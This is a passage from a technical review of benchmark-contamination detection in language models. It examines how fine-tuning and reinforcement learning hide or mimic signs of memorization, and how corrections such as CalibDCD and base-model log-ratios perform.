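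Min-K% and Min-K%++ rank in the opposite order on *OLMo-Detect*, another benchmark built on the same family of models. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched its members and non-members on quality, date and vocabulary where they could. For data from the post-training stages, Min-K% averaged 0.66 across four model sizes and Min-K%++ averaged 0.61. They found that the type of data mattered more than the training stage, with curated mathematics much easier to detect than other text. An auditor therefore can't assume that the correction in Min-K%++ will help on a particular benchmark, even before accounting for the effects of fine-tuning.

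## How fine-tuning hides memorization

When a test finds no sign of contamination in a chat model, the benchmark may never have been in the training data, or the model may have memorized it without the test detecting this. The second explanation is harder to rule out for a chat model than for a base model, partly because fine-tuning changes how the model responds to the prompt.

### Chat models asked for an exact continuation

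A base model that receives half a word problem usually writes the other half, because documents continue that way. A chat model receives the same words as a message and has been trained to reply. Given the first half of the FarmMath problem about Tomas and his honey, it may guess the question and answer it, summarize the text, or ask for the rest. Asking explicitly for the exact remainder doesn't always help, because the model may refuse to quote the dataset, or it may correct a misspelling in the published item, which turns an exact match into a near match.

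In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried guided completion on reasoning models. When given less than 80% of a question, the models answered it instead of continuing it. The researchers therefore hid only the last fifth, which weakens the test because short endings are easy to guess.

Even with this adjustment, completion had an AUROC of only 0.53 on a model that Wang and colleagues had trained on half of each benchmark. The prompt format is one likely cause. Another is that their SFT computed the loss on the responses alone, so it did little to teach the model the wording of the questions.

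Developers may also train a model to decline requests for long passages of protected text. A request to reproduce a benchmark item word for word looks much like one of these, so the model may refuse even if the benchmark's license allows copying. Such refusals remove some of the auditor's data whether or not the model memorized the item. Output filters instead check what the model has written and block or cut off long matches with protected text. Because the outputs they remove are mostly successful recitations, they bias the result towards a finding of no contamination.

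Research on extraction has found that models can store training text that ordinary prompts do not elicit.

An auditor can reduce the confusion by recording what kind of reply each prompt produced. Suppose a model has memorized 40 of 100 items but tries to continue the text for only 20, and is equally likely to try whether or not it has memorized the item. It will complete about eight items, which is 8% of all prompts but 40% of the attempts. The second figure is the better estimate of memorization. If a filter then blocks six of the eight successful completions, the auditor sees two successes in 14 visible attempts, or about 14%, which is also far too low.

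### Rewritten answers in SFT data

SFT examples often keep a benchmark's questions but replace its short answers with worked solutions, so the official answers may never appear in the training data in their published form. In *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024) tested whether five detectors could find this kind of contamination. Three were Min-K%, guided completion and a version of the Data Contamination Quiz. The fourth compares the probability of a dataset's examples in their published order with their probability in shuffled orders. In the fifth, which they designed, the model is given one example and must choose which of four others follows it in the dataset.

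They first ran the detectors on GPT-4, a Claude 3 model and the 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, using eight benchmarks. The detectors hardly agreed, and the strongest rank correlation between any two was 0.32. This doesn't necessarily mean the detectors failed, because nobody outside the companies knew which benchmarks had leaked. If none had, the detectors' results would vary for reasons unrelated to leaks, and there would be no reason to expect agreement.

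The controlled experiment is more informative. Samuel and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model for three passes over chosen fractions of six benchmarks, replacing every official answer with a step-by-step solution that Llama 2 wrote. The table shows quiz accuracy and the published Min-K% figures before and after this training. MMLU contains exam questions, BIG-Bench Hard contains varied reasoning tasks, ARC-Challenge covers school science, DROP tests reading comprehension, and GSM8K covers grade-school mathematics.

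| Benchmark split | Share used in training | Quiz accuracy | Min-K% figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU test | 100% | 0.29 → 0.33 | 7.40 → 5.46 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 100% | 0.33 → 0.38 | 8.40 → 4.47 |
| ARC-Challenge train | 50% | 0.27 → 0.29 | 7.72 → 5.94 |
| ARC-Challenge test | 0% | 0.25 → 0.31 | 7.72 → 5.99 |
| DROP train | 50% | 0.29 → 0.29 | 6.04 → 4.28 |
| DROP test | 0% | 0.38 → 0.33 | 5.50 → 4.07 |
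| HumanEval test | 25% | 0.75 → 0.76 | 6.88 → 5.16 |
| GSM8K train | 25% | 0.60 → 0.37 | 7.87 → 6.12 |
| GSM8K test | 0% | 0.62 → 0.57 | 7.88 → 6.23 |

Quiz accuracy rose more on the untouched ARC-Challenge test split than on either fully leaked benchmark, and it fell sharply on the partly leaked GSM8K split. Guided completion did no better. It produced four near matches among ten HumanEval items before training, enough to flag the benchmark under the usual rule, but none after training on a quarter of HumanEval.

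The Min-K% figures that Samuel and colleagues published probably have their sign reversed, because they are positive and an average of log-probabilities can't be. If so, the lower figures mean that the text became more probable, as one would expect after training on it. Samuel and colleagues read them as a fall in probability and call the result counterintuitive.

The Min-K% figures are still useless for finding the leak, because they fell almost as much on the clean splits. They fell by 1.78 on the leaked ARC-Challenge split and 1.73 on the clean one, and by 1.75 and 1.65 for GSM8K. DROP had the largest difference, 1.76 against 1.43, but this is small compared with the typical spread of about 1 between items. Most of the change came from fine-tuning in general.

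Without benchmark scores for the fine-tuned model, it is hard to know how much the model had memorized. It may have learned little about the individual items from three passes over rewritten answers, in which case there was little memorization to detect.

### GRPO after contaminated SFT

Wang and colleagues measured benchmark scores as well as detectability. They took six benchmarks, five in mathematics and one in graduate-level science, and randomly assigned half of each to the training data. They used QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, to write solutions to these 622 questions, then added three copies of each question and solution to 10,000 other examples. They ran SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes over this data, so the model saw each leaked question 15 times.

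They report an average pass@1 (the share of problems a model solves with a single sampled answer) of 38.4% after SFT on the clean examples alone and 47.2% with the leaked questions included.

An outsider wouldn't have the solutions used in training, so the researchers had the model write eight responses to each question and scored those. The loss test and Min-K% both reached an average AUROC of 0.75. LiRA, a likelihood-ratio test that divides the model's average log-probability by a reference model's, reached 0.89, but subtracting the two instead gave only 0.66.

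The researchers then trained the contaminated model with GRPO on mathematics problems that did not overlap with the benchmarks.

| Detector | AUROC after SFT | After 64 GRPO steps | After 156 GRPO steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Min-K% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| LiRA | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| CDD | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Completion | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

GRPO training weakened the evidence of the leak more than it reduced the leak's benefit. Before GRPO, the contaminated model scored 8.8 points higher than the clean model. After 64 steps, it still scored 5.0 points higher than a clean model with the same training. Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated model after GRPO with the clean model before it. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the like-for-like gap fell only from 7.4 to 6.3 points, while the loss test's AUROC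 fell from 0.85 to 0.68.

Further training in general doesn't seem to explain the drop. After four more passes of SFT on clean data, the contamination was still detectable and the average score was 47.5%. After 64 steps of RAFT, which samples solutions and runs SFT on the correct ones, the loss test's AUROC rose slightly to 0.78.

### The role of clipping

GRPO differs from RAFT in several ways, but Wang and colleagues attribute the lost evidence to clipping. For each token in a sampled solution, GRPO divides the token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the version that generated the solution. Clipping limits this ratio, commonly to between 0.8 and 1.2. With these limits, a token in a rewarded solution stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.12.

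Their explanation concerns the loss of the model's own correct solutions. This loss is lower for leaked questions than for held-out ones, and the detectors rely on that gap. For a small update of size η, they derive

change in loss ≈ −η × μ + η × β.

Here μ is the average push that training gives to the tokens of correct solutions, and β is the covariance between a solution's loss and the total push it receives. The model already solves many of the leaked questions, so training has more to improve on the held-out questions, and μ is larger for them. This alone would narrow the gap.

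RAFT gives the largest updates to improbable correct solutions. This makes β positive, especially for held-out questions, whose correct solutions vary more in probability. Wang and colleagues argue that β then offsets μ, so the gap in loss between held-out and leaked questions persists. Clipping limits the updates to improbable solutions, which makes β negative, again mostly for held-out questions, and the loss on those questions falls towards the loss on the leaked ones.

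To illustrate with invented figures, suppose correct responses have an average log-probability per token of −0.30 for leaked questions and −0.45 for held-out ones, with a standard deviation of 0.16 in each group. If both are normally distributed, a detector that uses this average has an AUROC of 0.75. After GRPO, the averages might be −0.20 and −0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the AUROC falls to 0.56. The model has become more confident on both groups, but it is now almost as confident on the held-out questions as on the leaked ones.

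Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by removing clipping while keeping the probability ratio. The loss test's AUROC fell by 14.2 points on a 100-point scale after GRPO with clipping and by 2.2 points after GRPO without it. With RAFT++, a version of RAFT that adds the ratio and clipping, the AUROC fell by 17.9 points with clipping and by 1.1 points without it.

These comparisons are better evidence than the derivation, which assumes that the developer runs reinforcement learning on both halves of the benchmark and that the probabilities for each prompt can change independently. The main experiments trained on unrelated problems, and if the probabilities did change independently, that training could not affect the benchmark questions at all. However, each run in the comparisons lasted 64 steps or until just before the model collapsed, so if training without clipping collapsed early,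 the shorter run could account for part of the smaller effect.

### How widely the GRPO result applies

The detectors in these experiments measured the model's confidence in solutions it had just written, not its recall of a fixed text. When Wang and colleagues scored the question wording instead, the loss test was close to chance (AUROC 0.52) even before any reinforcement learning. GRPO therefore removed a difference in confidence, and the results don't show whether someone who had the exact solutions used in SFT could still detect after GRPO that the model had been trained on them.

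Half of every six-benchmark average comes from three small benchmarks, the two AIME sets and the 40-question AMC set. Each half of an AIME set has 15 problems, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11. The finding still holds on the three larger benchmarks, where the average AUROC for Min-K% was 0.70 after SFT, 0.59 after 64 steps of GRPO and 0.52 after 156.

The evidence lasted longer outside mathematics. On MMLU-Pro questions from subjects such as law and history, 64 steps of GRPO reduced the loss test's AUROC only from 0.94 to 0.89 and LiRA's from 0.97 to 0.94, so an auditor could still have detected that leak easily. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the loss test's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.54.

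The main runs had at most 156 steps, while developers may train advanced reasoning models for thousands. Wang and colleagues expect longer training to push every detector close to chance, and one longer run supports this. When they trained a contaminated 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for 280 steps, LiRA's average AUROC on the two AIME sets and AMC fell from 0.91 to near chance. However, those are the three smallest benchmarks, and LiRA still reached 0.72 on the 7-billion-parameter model at step 156.

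In a large training run, contamination may leave little evidence for reinforcement learning to remove. WildTrace also tested detectors that score a model's own responses. After SFT on 2.15 million examples, but before DPO or reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues found that the perplexity of generated responses gave AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.52, close to chance. By contrast, contamination in Wang and colleagues' experiment was initially unusually easy to detect because training included 15 exposures per question among only about 12,000 examples.

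### Reasoning models contaminated in a last SFT step

A developer might also train a reasoning model on benchmark questions as the final step. Wang and colleagues simulated this with four models that already wrote long chains of reasoning, three of them from DeepSeek's R1 series. They ran SFT for seven passes on only the leaked halves of the six benchmarks, with worked solutions, and did no further training that could have hidden the effect.

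Average pass@1 rose from 48.4% to 60.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of R1 and from 59.8% to 69.2% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen version, but by only 2.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version. Detection was poor for all of them. Wang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.587 for LiRA, which matches the mean of the three smaller models. Including the largest model raises the average to 0.604. The loss test's AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.63.

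Training on the leaked half raised the log-probabilities the models assigned to their responses to those questions, but it raised them by a similar amount on the held-out half. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned something that applies to similar questions, beyond the particular solutions in the training data. A detector that compares the two halves therefore finds little difference, even though the developer trained directly on one of them.

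If accuracy also rose on the held-out half, some of the gain in scores was real improvement on that type of problem, or at least familiarity with its format. Separate accuracy figures for the two halves would show how much of the gain depended on having seen the questions. An outside auditor couldn't make that comparison, because in a real case the developer would probably have trained on the whole benchmark.

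Short answers again leave more evidence of contamination. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the loss test reached 0.76 on the non-science questions from MMLU-Pro and 0.57 on LiveCodeBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models don't memorize a single long chain of reasoning, because many different chains can lead to the same answer.

### Forgetting and concealment

A detector can also lose its signal because the model has forgotten the benchmark. To distinguish forgetting from concealment, researchers need to check whether the contaminated model still has an advantage over a model that never saw the benchmark but was otherwise trained identically. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for leaks during SFT. Studies of leaks during pretraining have mostly tracked either the scores or the loss.

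Models do forget benchmark answers during pretraining. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted the correct answers to questions from seven benchmarks into a model's pretraining data and found that much of the effect on accuracy disappeared as training continued. With 144 repetitions, the effect was still statistically significant after further training on five times the amount of data usually considered optimal for a model of that size. It was also significant at the lowest repetition rate but not at intermediate ones, which the paper attributes to differences between the groups of questions.

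Test-set contamination may still affect the chat model even if its effect seems to have faded by the end of pretraining. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens. They trained a clean and a contaminated version of each model, adding five copies of two test sets, GSM8K and the Python benchmark MBPP, to the first 2 billion tokens of the contaminated version. Contamination raised scores sharply at first, but by the end the two versions scored about the same. They then trained both versions identically, using SFT or GRPO on the benchmarks' official training splits, with no test items.

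After post-training, the contaminated version's advantage returned. It was more than 2 points in most cases and about 4 points at most. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that the models had retained the leaked information and that fine-tuning made it usable again. The gaps are small given the number of test questions. By the study's own formula, the 95% interval for a difference on GSM8K's 1,319 questions is about ±3.7 points when accuracy is near 60%, and that doesn't include variation between training runs. The main evidence that the advantage returned is that the same pattern appears across models and tasks.

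After GRPO, the contaminated models also did somewhat better on GSMPlus and HumanEval, two benchmarks that the researchers had not inserted. The researchers took this as a sign that GRPO turns some of the leaked material into general skill. HumanEval is the better control. GSMPlus is weak support because its creators made it by editing GSM8K problems, so a model that memorized the originals could have an advantage there too. The study ran no detectors, so it can't show whether the leak became easier or harder to find when the scores diverged again.

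*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports how SFT on the official MATH training set affected models pretrained on different numbers of copies of the MATH test set, a collection of competition problems. SFT lowered the loss on the test set when pretraining had included fewer than ten copies, made no difference at ten and raised the loss above that. Clean SFT therefore brought the losses of lightly and heavily contaminated models closer together, which makes loss a poorer guide to how many copies had leaked. The rise in loss may reflect partial forgetting or a shift towards the wording of the training solutions, and the loss alone cannot distinguish these.

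Dai and colleagues tried to separate what a model stores from what it expresses. They trained linear predictors to recover the next token of a solution from the model's internal activations at each layer, then compared their predictions with those the model's own output layer would make from the same activations. They trained Tulu 2, an open 7-billion-parameter chat model, with reinforcement learning that rewards reconstructing solutions. This training worsened the output layer's predictions by up to 0.83 nats per token but changed the amount the linear predictors could recover by no more than 0.10.

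A solution can therefore become much less probable in the output while the activations still contain nearly as much information about it. This doesn't show that the model kept a stored copy, because the activations also help predict solutions that were never in the training data. The output layer's predictions worsened less for members than for non-members, by about 0.2 nats per token at the final layer in one version of the method. This widened the gap between the two groups, whereas Wang and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO narrowed it, so reinforcement learning doesn't always conceal contamination.

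Dai and colleagues found that when benchmark questions entered through reinforcement learning itself, the model's behavior changed but likelihood-based detection did not improve. They also cite Tao and colleagues' finding that rewarded questions produce more stable and less varied reasoning, which an auditor could look for instead. WildTrace tested two detectors for reinforcement learning data, Tao and colleagues' Self-Critique and Min-kNN, after training on 170,000 prompts. Across four kinds of task, Self-Critique averaged an AUROC of 0.50 and Min-kNN 0.51, both about chance.

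## How fine-tuning produces false signs of memorization

A contamination test can also flag a chat model for a benchmark that its developer never used. Fine-tuning can make a text more probable, repeated answers more alike and the model better at guessing what an auditor has hidden. The tests rely on these changes as signs of exposure, but all three can occur without it.

### Familiarity with the task

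Developers often train models on the kind of task a benchmark tests. They may use its official training split or add many similar questions from elsewhere. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that it can distort comparisons between models.

"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At the same amount of pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half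 a point and were no longer statistically significant. Tests on another 36 instruction-tuned and chat models gave similar results.

An auditor could easily mistake the original gaps for leaks, because a leak also gives a model higher scores than its compute would predict. A second experiment makes leaks a less likely explanation. Evaluators usually score two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, by the cloze method, which leaves the list of options out of the prompt. The model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. With this scoring, newer and older models did about equally well. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with all the options listed, the newer models were 12 points ahead on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU to cloze scoring reduced their lead there from 7 points to less than 1.

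If the newer models had memorized the correct answers, they should also have done better under cloze scoring. The results are averages over many models, so they don't rule out memorization in any particular one. But they show how a text-only test that compares scores on old and new questions can falsely suggest memorization. If the benchmark is multiple-choice and the new questions are open-ended, a model trained on multiple-choice questions may do much better on the benchmark without having seen any of its items.

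Accuracy is only indirect evidence about the loss test and Min-K%, because they use the probability of a text. Cloze scoring compares the options' probabilities with one another, so it would miss a rise in all of them. Two experiments described earlier give more direct evidence. In Samuel and colleagues' work, SFT changed Min-K% almost as much on clean splits as on leaked ones, and SFT on MATH's training split lowered lightly contaminated models' loss on the test split.

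Fine-tuning can produce false signs of memorization by teaching the model a benchmark's formatting. GSM8K's official solutions repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, which is unusual elsewhere. Suppose Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the ten least probable tokens in such a solution, and these are four bracket tokens at −6 and six other tokens at −3. The score is −4.2. After SFT on the training split, the model gives the brackets a high probability, so four tokens at −2.5 replace them in the average and the score rises to −2.8. This would happen for every GSM8K test item, whether or not it had leaked.

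The error largely disappears if the reference set uses the same brackets, because training on the official split then raises scores on the reference set too. A reference set of ordinary textbook problems wouldn't correct the error.

### Benchmark text written by a language model

Some benchmark creators use language models to write questions or worked solutions. A language model picks tokens to which it assigns high probability, and other models trained on similar data tend to assign those tokens high probability too. Machine-written text can therefore look memorized even when the model being tested was never trained on it.

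Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, measured this on GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open base model trained on the Pile. They took members and non-members from the Wikipedia and arXiv parts of MIMIR. They then gave another model the first 30 tokens of each non-member, let it continue for up to 200, and replaced the non-member with this machine-written text.

The AUROC was 0.66 with the original human-written non-members. It fell to 0.20 with continuations by Llama 3.1, so in 80% of comparisons the machine-written text looked more like training data than actual training data did. It was 0.39 with continuations by GPT-3.5. When GPT-Neo wrote the continuations itself, the AUROC of Min-K%++ was close to zero.

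The practical effect of an AUROC of 0.20 depends on where the auditor sets the threshold. Suppose the scores in all three groups are normally distributed with the same spread. A threshold that flags 5% of the human-written non-members would then flag about 14% of the members and 55% of the Llama continuations. An auditor who calibrated the test on questions written by teachers and applied it to a machine-written benchmark could similarly flag questions the model was never trained on.

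Conversely, reference questions written by a language model can hide contamination, because they may be so familiar to the tested model that a leaked, human-written benchmark seems clean by comparison.

Naseh and Mireshghallah suggest that dividing the loss by compressed size may make the test more robust, because the zlib score's AUROC usually stayed above 0.5. But some of its results were suspiciously high. Its AUROC was 0.958 for Wikipedia with Llama 2 continuations, yet it did little better than chance on MIMIR's human-written texts with the somewhat larger Pythia-6.9B. The zlib score was probably also detecting machine-written text, but ranking it as less like training data. If so, it could miss a leak in a machine-written benchmark.

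The target in this experiment was a base model. A chat model is further trained on assistant replies, many of them written by other models, so it may assign even higher probability to machine-written solutions. It would also assign high probability to any worked solution that opens by restating the problem, numbers its steps and ends with a polite summary, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Samples that vary too little

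CDD flags a benchmark item when a model's sampled answers to it are nearly identical. *Generalization or Memorization* justifies this by calculating that if a model's output tokens have an average probability of 0.95, two samples have only about a 0.5% chance of sharing the same 100 tokens. Near-identical samples should therefore be rare unless the model has memorized an answer.

The result depends heavily on the assumed probability per token. At 0.99, the chance of reproducing a given 100-token answer is about 37%. For a 20-token answer, the chance is 36% even at 0.95. Fine-tuning can raise these probabilities substantially. For example, the chat version of Qwen3-14B gave much less varied answers than its base model.

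Under CDD's default settings, the auditor draws 50 samples and flags the item if more than 1% of them are close to the greedy output, so one close sample is enough. If each sample has a 0.6% chance of matching the greedy output exactly, CDD would flag about a quarter of unseen items, before counting near matches.

The researchers used much stricter settings for ChatGPT, requiring exact matches in more than 20% of samples. The table gives their results for two versions of the model, from June and November 2023. The reworked HumanEval has new function signatures, different example tests, and task descriptions translated into German, French and Chinese. The 90 CodeForces problems are easy programming problems published after the model's training data ended.

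| Problems | Solved in one attempt, June → November | Flagged by CDD, June → November |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 61% → 72% | 24% → 41% |
| HumanEval, reworked | 43% → 47% | 10% → 11% |
| CodeForces, from May 2023 | 6% → 8% | 0% → 0% |

They conclude that ChatGPT was probably contaminated with HumanEval and that the contamination grew over time. The CodeForces result supports this only weakly, because ChatGPT failed more than 90% of those problems. A model's answers are likely to vary when it can't solve a problem, but may repeat the same short function when the problem is easy, whether or not the problem was in its training data.

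The reworked problems are a better control because they require much the same programs. If the November version's output had simply become less varied in general, CDD should also have flagged many more of these problems, but the share hardly changed. This favors exposure as an explanation for the rise. However, the reworked problems were also harder for the model, so some of the difference between the two versions of HumanEval may come from confidence.

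*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) offers some evidence that fine-tuning doesn't automatically cause false alarms. Sela fine-tuned Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters on 300 ordinary GSM8K problems, plus up to ten copies each of 100 others to simulate a leak. After full fine-tuning with ten copies, an average of 34% of the largest model's samples on the leaked problems were close to its greedy output. On 100 held-out problems, the share stayed at zero.

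Other conditions in the experiment show that CDD detects repetitive output, which exposure doesn't always produce. Sela also trained the models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters. With the smallest LoRA setting and three passes over the data, the model learned GSM8K's format but wrote a different solution each time. CDD was at chance even with ten copies, while perplexity distinguished leaked from clean problems with 78% accuracy. Across 27 combinations of dataset, training method and number of copies, CDD exceeded 55% accuracy in 7 and perplexity in 26.

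In the Pythia experiments, only memorization made the output repetitive. A large model trained with RLHF may give repetitive answers for other reasons, and the experiments didn't include RLHF or models that large. The absence of false alarms is therefore only limited evidence that the method would avoid them on current chat models.

### Good guesses at hidden text

Some tests ask a model to perform a task, such as filling in a blank or choosing the original text from several versions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrating Post-Training Feature Shifts for LLM Data Contamination Detection* that the results may depend on how well the model can do the task. A better model may pass more often on items it has never seen.

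For example, a model may correctly fill in a hidden answer option without having memorized it. Suppose a question asks for the price of a $40 shirt after a 25% discount, and the visible options are $30, $10 and $15. The hidden option is $50, which a student would get by adding the discount. The other wrong options also come from common mistakes, so a model that is good at arithmetic and familiar with such mistakes could infer the missing one.

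Instruction tuning can raise the success rate even if it doesn't improve the guesses. Suppose a base model's guesses at the hidden options are right 15% of the time, but it guesses in only 40% of its replies and continues the text some other way in the rest. It gets 6% of the options right. A chat version with the same knowledge that always follows the request gets 15%. On 200 questions, this is 12 correct guesses against 30, a statistically significant difference that an auditor might attribute to a leak during fine-tuning.

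Guided completion has a similar problem, because a model can guess stock endings such as "How many jars are left?" The judge rule flags a whole split after one exact match in ten items, so a model with a 10% chance of guessing each ending would trigger it on a clean split about 65% of the time.

### VeilProbe before and after instruction tuning

Yang and colleagues measured how instruction tuning affects VeilProbe, a text-only detector that Hu, Shang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Automated Detection of Pre-training Text in Black-box LLMs*. The auditor gives the tested model a passage without instructions and collects three continuations. A small, separate network learns to predict the continuations from the passages, and its internal activations are used as numerical features of each passage. The auditor also replaces the most influential 10% of the tokens with synonyms and records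 how the features change.

A classifier then learns a typical set of features for members and another for non-members, using about 50 texts of known membership. Its score for a new text is

score = distance from the typical non-member − distance from the typical member,

so a higher score suggests membership. Hu and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.96 on BookTection, a collection of passages from 165 books, for three different models.

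These figures may partly reflect differences between the books. The small network processes the passages as well as the continuations, so its features can contain information about wording and topic. BookTection was also developed from BookMIA, a set of book excerpts that Das and colleagues separated using word counts alone. VeilProbe's classifier could likewise learn to distinguish older books from newer ones.

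Yang and colleagues ran VeilProbe on BookTection with Qwen2.5-7B and then with its instruct version, keeping the other settings the same. The table also includes the instruct version after a correction they call CalibDCD. The last two columns assume the auditor tests 1,000 texts, including 100 members. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector flags 45 of the 900 non-members.

| Tested model | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | Members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
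|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.936 | 68.2% | 68 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.888 | 53.6% | 54 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with CalibDCD | 0.917 | 68.6% | 69 | 60% |

Even on the base model, about two in five accusations would be wrong. Instruction tuning makes each accusation slightly less reliable and causes the auditor to miss another 15 members. Reliability could fall further if the auditor kept the base model's threshold.

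Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to assistant-style output that raises the scores of non-members. This is plausible because an instruct model may summarize or comment on a book passage where a base model would continue the story. But AUROC and TPR would also fall if members' scores had gone down, so these figures alone can't confirm the explanation.

The drop is too large to come from the choice of 1,900 test texts alone. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models and has no error bars. The classifier also learned from only 100 labelled texts, and a different 100 might give a somewhat different result. Any date differences between the books are the same for both models, so they probably don't explain the drop, although they may have kept both AUROCs high.

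### The CalibDCD correction

CalibDCD is designed to find the changes in a detector's features that make non-members look like members, and to reduce their influence. It needs texts that the auditor knows were not in the pretraining data. The auditor runs the detector on each text in its normal form and with ten variations of the prompt. Eight variations put a cue such as "Answer:" or "Summary:" before the text, and two change the chat-template markers around the start of the assistant's reply.

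The texts are known non-members, so any rise in their scores is in the wrong direction. For each variation, the auditor averages the score changes across the texts, counting a fall as zero. If a variation changed the scores of four texts by +0.2, +0.1, 0 and −0.1, its average would be 0.075. CalibDCD keeps the three variations with the highest averages.

For each of the three variations, CalibDCD then finds the main directions in which the features moved, giving more weight to texts whose scores rose more. Each text's feature values form a vector, and a direction is a pattern of change across many of those values at once. CalibDCD keeps only the directions that the variations share almost completely, to exclude effects specific to one prompt.

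The correction removes some or all of a text's features along these directions:

z′ = z − λ × z_shared.

Here z is the original feature vector, z_shared is its component along the shared directions, and λ is between 0.7 and 1. For example, if there were only two features and the first were the shared direction, a text with features (3, 2) would become (0.3, 2) at λ = 0.9. Removing the whole shared component could discard real evidence of membership, because members may also differ from non-members along it. CalibDCD chooses the correction that most lowers the scores of known non-members, then retrains the classifier on the corrected features. The prompt for the actual test stays the same.

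Yang and colleagues tried the correction on three post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. They used four datasets and two detectors, VeilProbe and DPDLLM, which uses a second language model to compute features from generated text. AUROC and TPR at 5% FPR improved in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and detector. On average, AUROC rose by 2.1 percentage points and TPR by 7.0, from about 35% to 42%. If 10% of the texts were members, the share of flagged texts that were members would rise from 44% to 48% at these rates.

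The evaluation of CalibDCD's correction may exaggerate these gains. About half of the non-members outside the classifier's training set were used for calibration and also kept in the pool used to measure performance. The correction was therefore chosen partly to lower the scores of texts on which it was later tested. Testing on a separate set of non-members would give a fairer estimate.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from undoing the effects of post-training. Replacing the prompt variations that raised scores most with three random ones still gave an average TPR of 38.7% and kept more than half of the gain. Perhaps any correction that removes prompt-sensitive features helps somewhat. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the shifts may come from the dataset, the sampling method or the detector itself. Testing CalibDCD on the base version of Qwen would have helped settle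 this, because a similar gain there couldn't come from undoing instruction tuning.

The researchers also examined 201 non-members that the detectors had wrongly flagged and whose scores had risen under the selected prompt variations. After the correction, 90 of them fell below the threshold. The total number of false positives did not fall, because the researchers reset the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at 5%, so other non-members must have replaced those 90. The benefit of the correction is that the detector caught more members at the same false-positive rate.

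An auditor of a closed model may have trouble meeting CalibDCD's requirements. Texts written after the model's training cutoff are safe non-members if the developer has published a reliable date. But if the known members are all older, the classifier may learn to recognize dates, as with WikiMIA, one of the four datasets in the evaluation. The auditor also needs confirmed members to train the classifier, and CalibDCD does not provide them.

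The other three datasets contain passages from books and scientific papers. Benchmark questions are usually shorter and more uniform, and a chat model is likely to answer them. Both the drop after instruction tuning and the gain from the correction could therefore be quite different in a benchmark audit.

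## Comparing the chat model with its base model or with a further-trained copy

A chat model may assign a text high probability because the text is easy to predict, because it leaked into the training data, or because fine-tuning favored its style. An auditor who also has the base model can largely rule out the first explanation by comparing the two models' scores on the text.

### The log-ratio

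The log-ratio is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

log-ratio = log p_chat(text) − log p_base(text).

It is the reference-model score with the base model as the reference and the sign reversed, so a higher value suggests membership. Auditors usually divide it by the number of tokens. A text that is hard for the base model to predict is usually hard for the chat model too, so most of the difficulty cancels, leaving what fine-tuning changed.

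Suppose two benchmark items each have a 20-token solution. Many web pages reprint solution A, and the base model memorized it in pretraining. Solution B wasn't in the pretraining data but leaked into the SFT data. The table gives invented log-probabilities per token. The last column is the log-ratio minus 0.40, the average the auditor found for clean solutions in the same format.

| Solution | Base model | Chat model | Log-ratio | Log-ratio minus reference set |
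|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, leaked in pretraining | −0.30 | −0.25 | +0.05 | −0.35 |
| B, leaked in SFT | −1.60 | −0.90 | +0.70 | +0.30 |

The loss test on the chat model would rank A as the more likely member. The log-ratio ranks B higher, because fine-tuning made B about 1.2 million times as probable over its 20 tokens. The log-ratio doesn't reveal A's leak, because both models memorized A. An early leak can also hide a later one. Even if A had leaked again during SFT, its log-ratio could not exceed +0.30, because a log-probability can't rise above zero.

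The reference set is necessary because SFT also makes clean solutions more probable. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on 10,000 educational texts. The average loss fell by 0.393 nats per token on those texts and by 0.331 on texts from the same source that were left out of fine-tuning. So about 84% of the drop on the fine-tuning texts would have happened without training on those particular texts.

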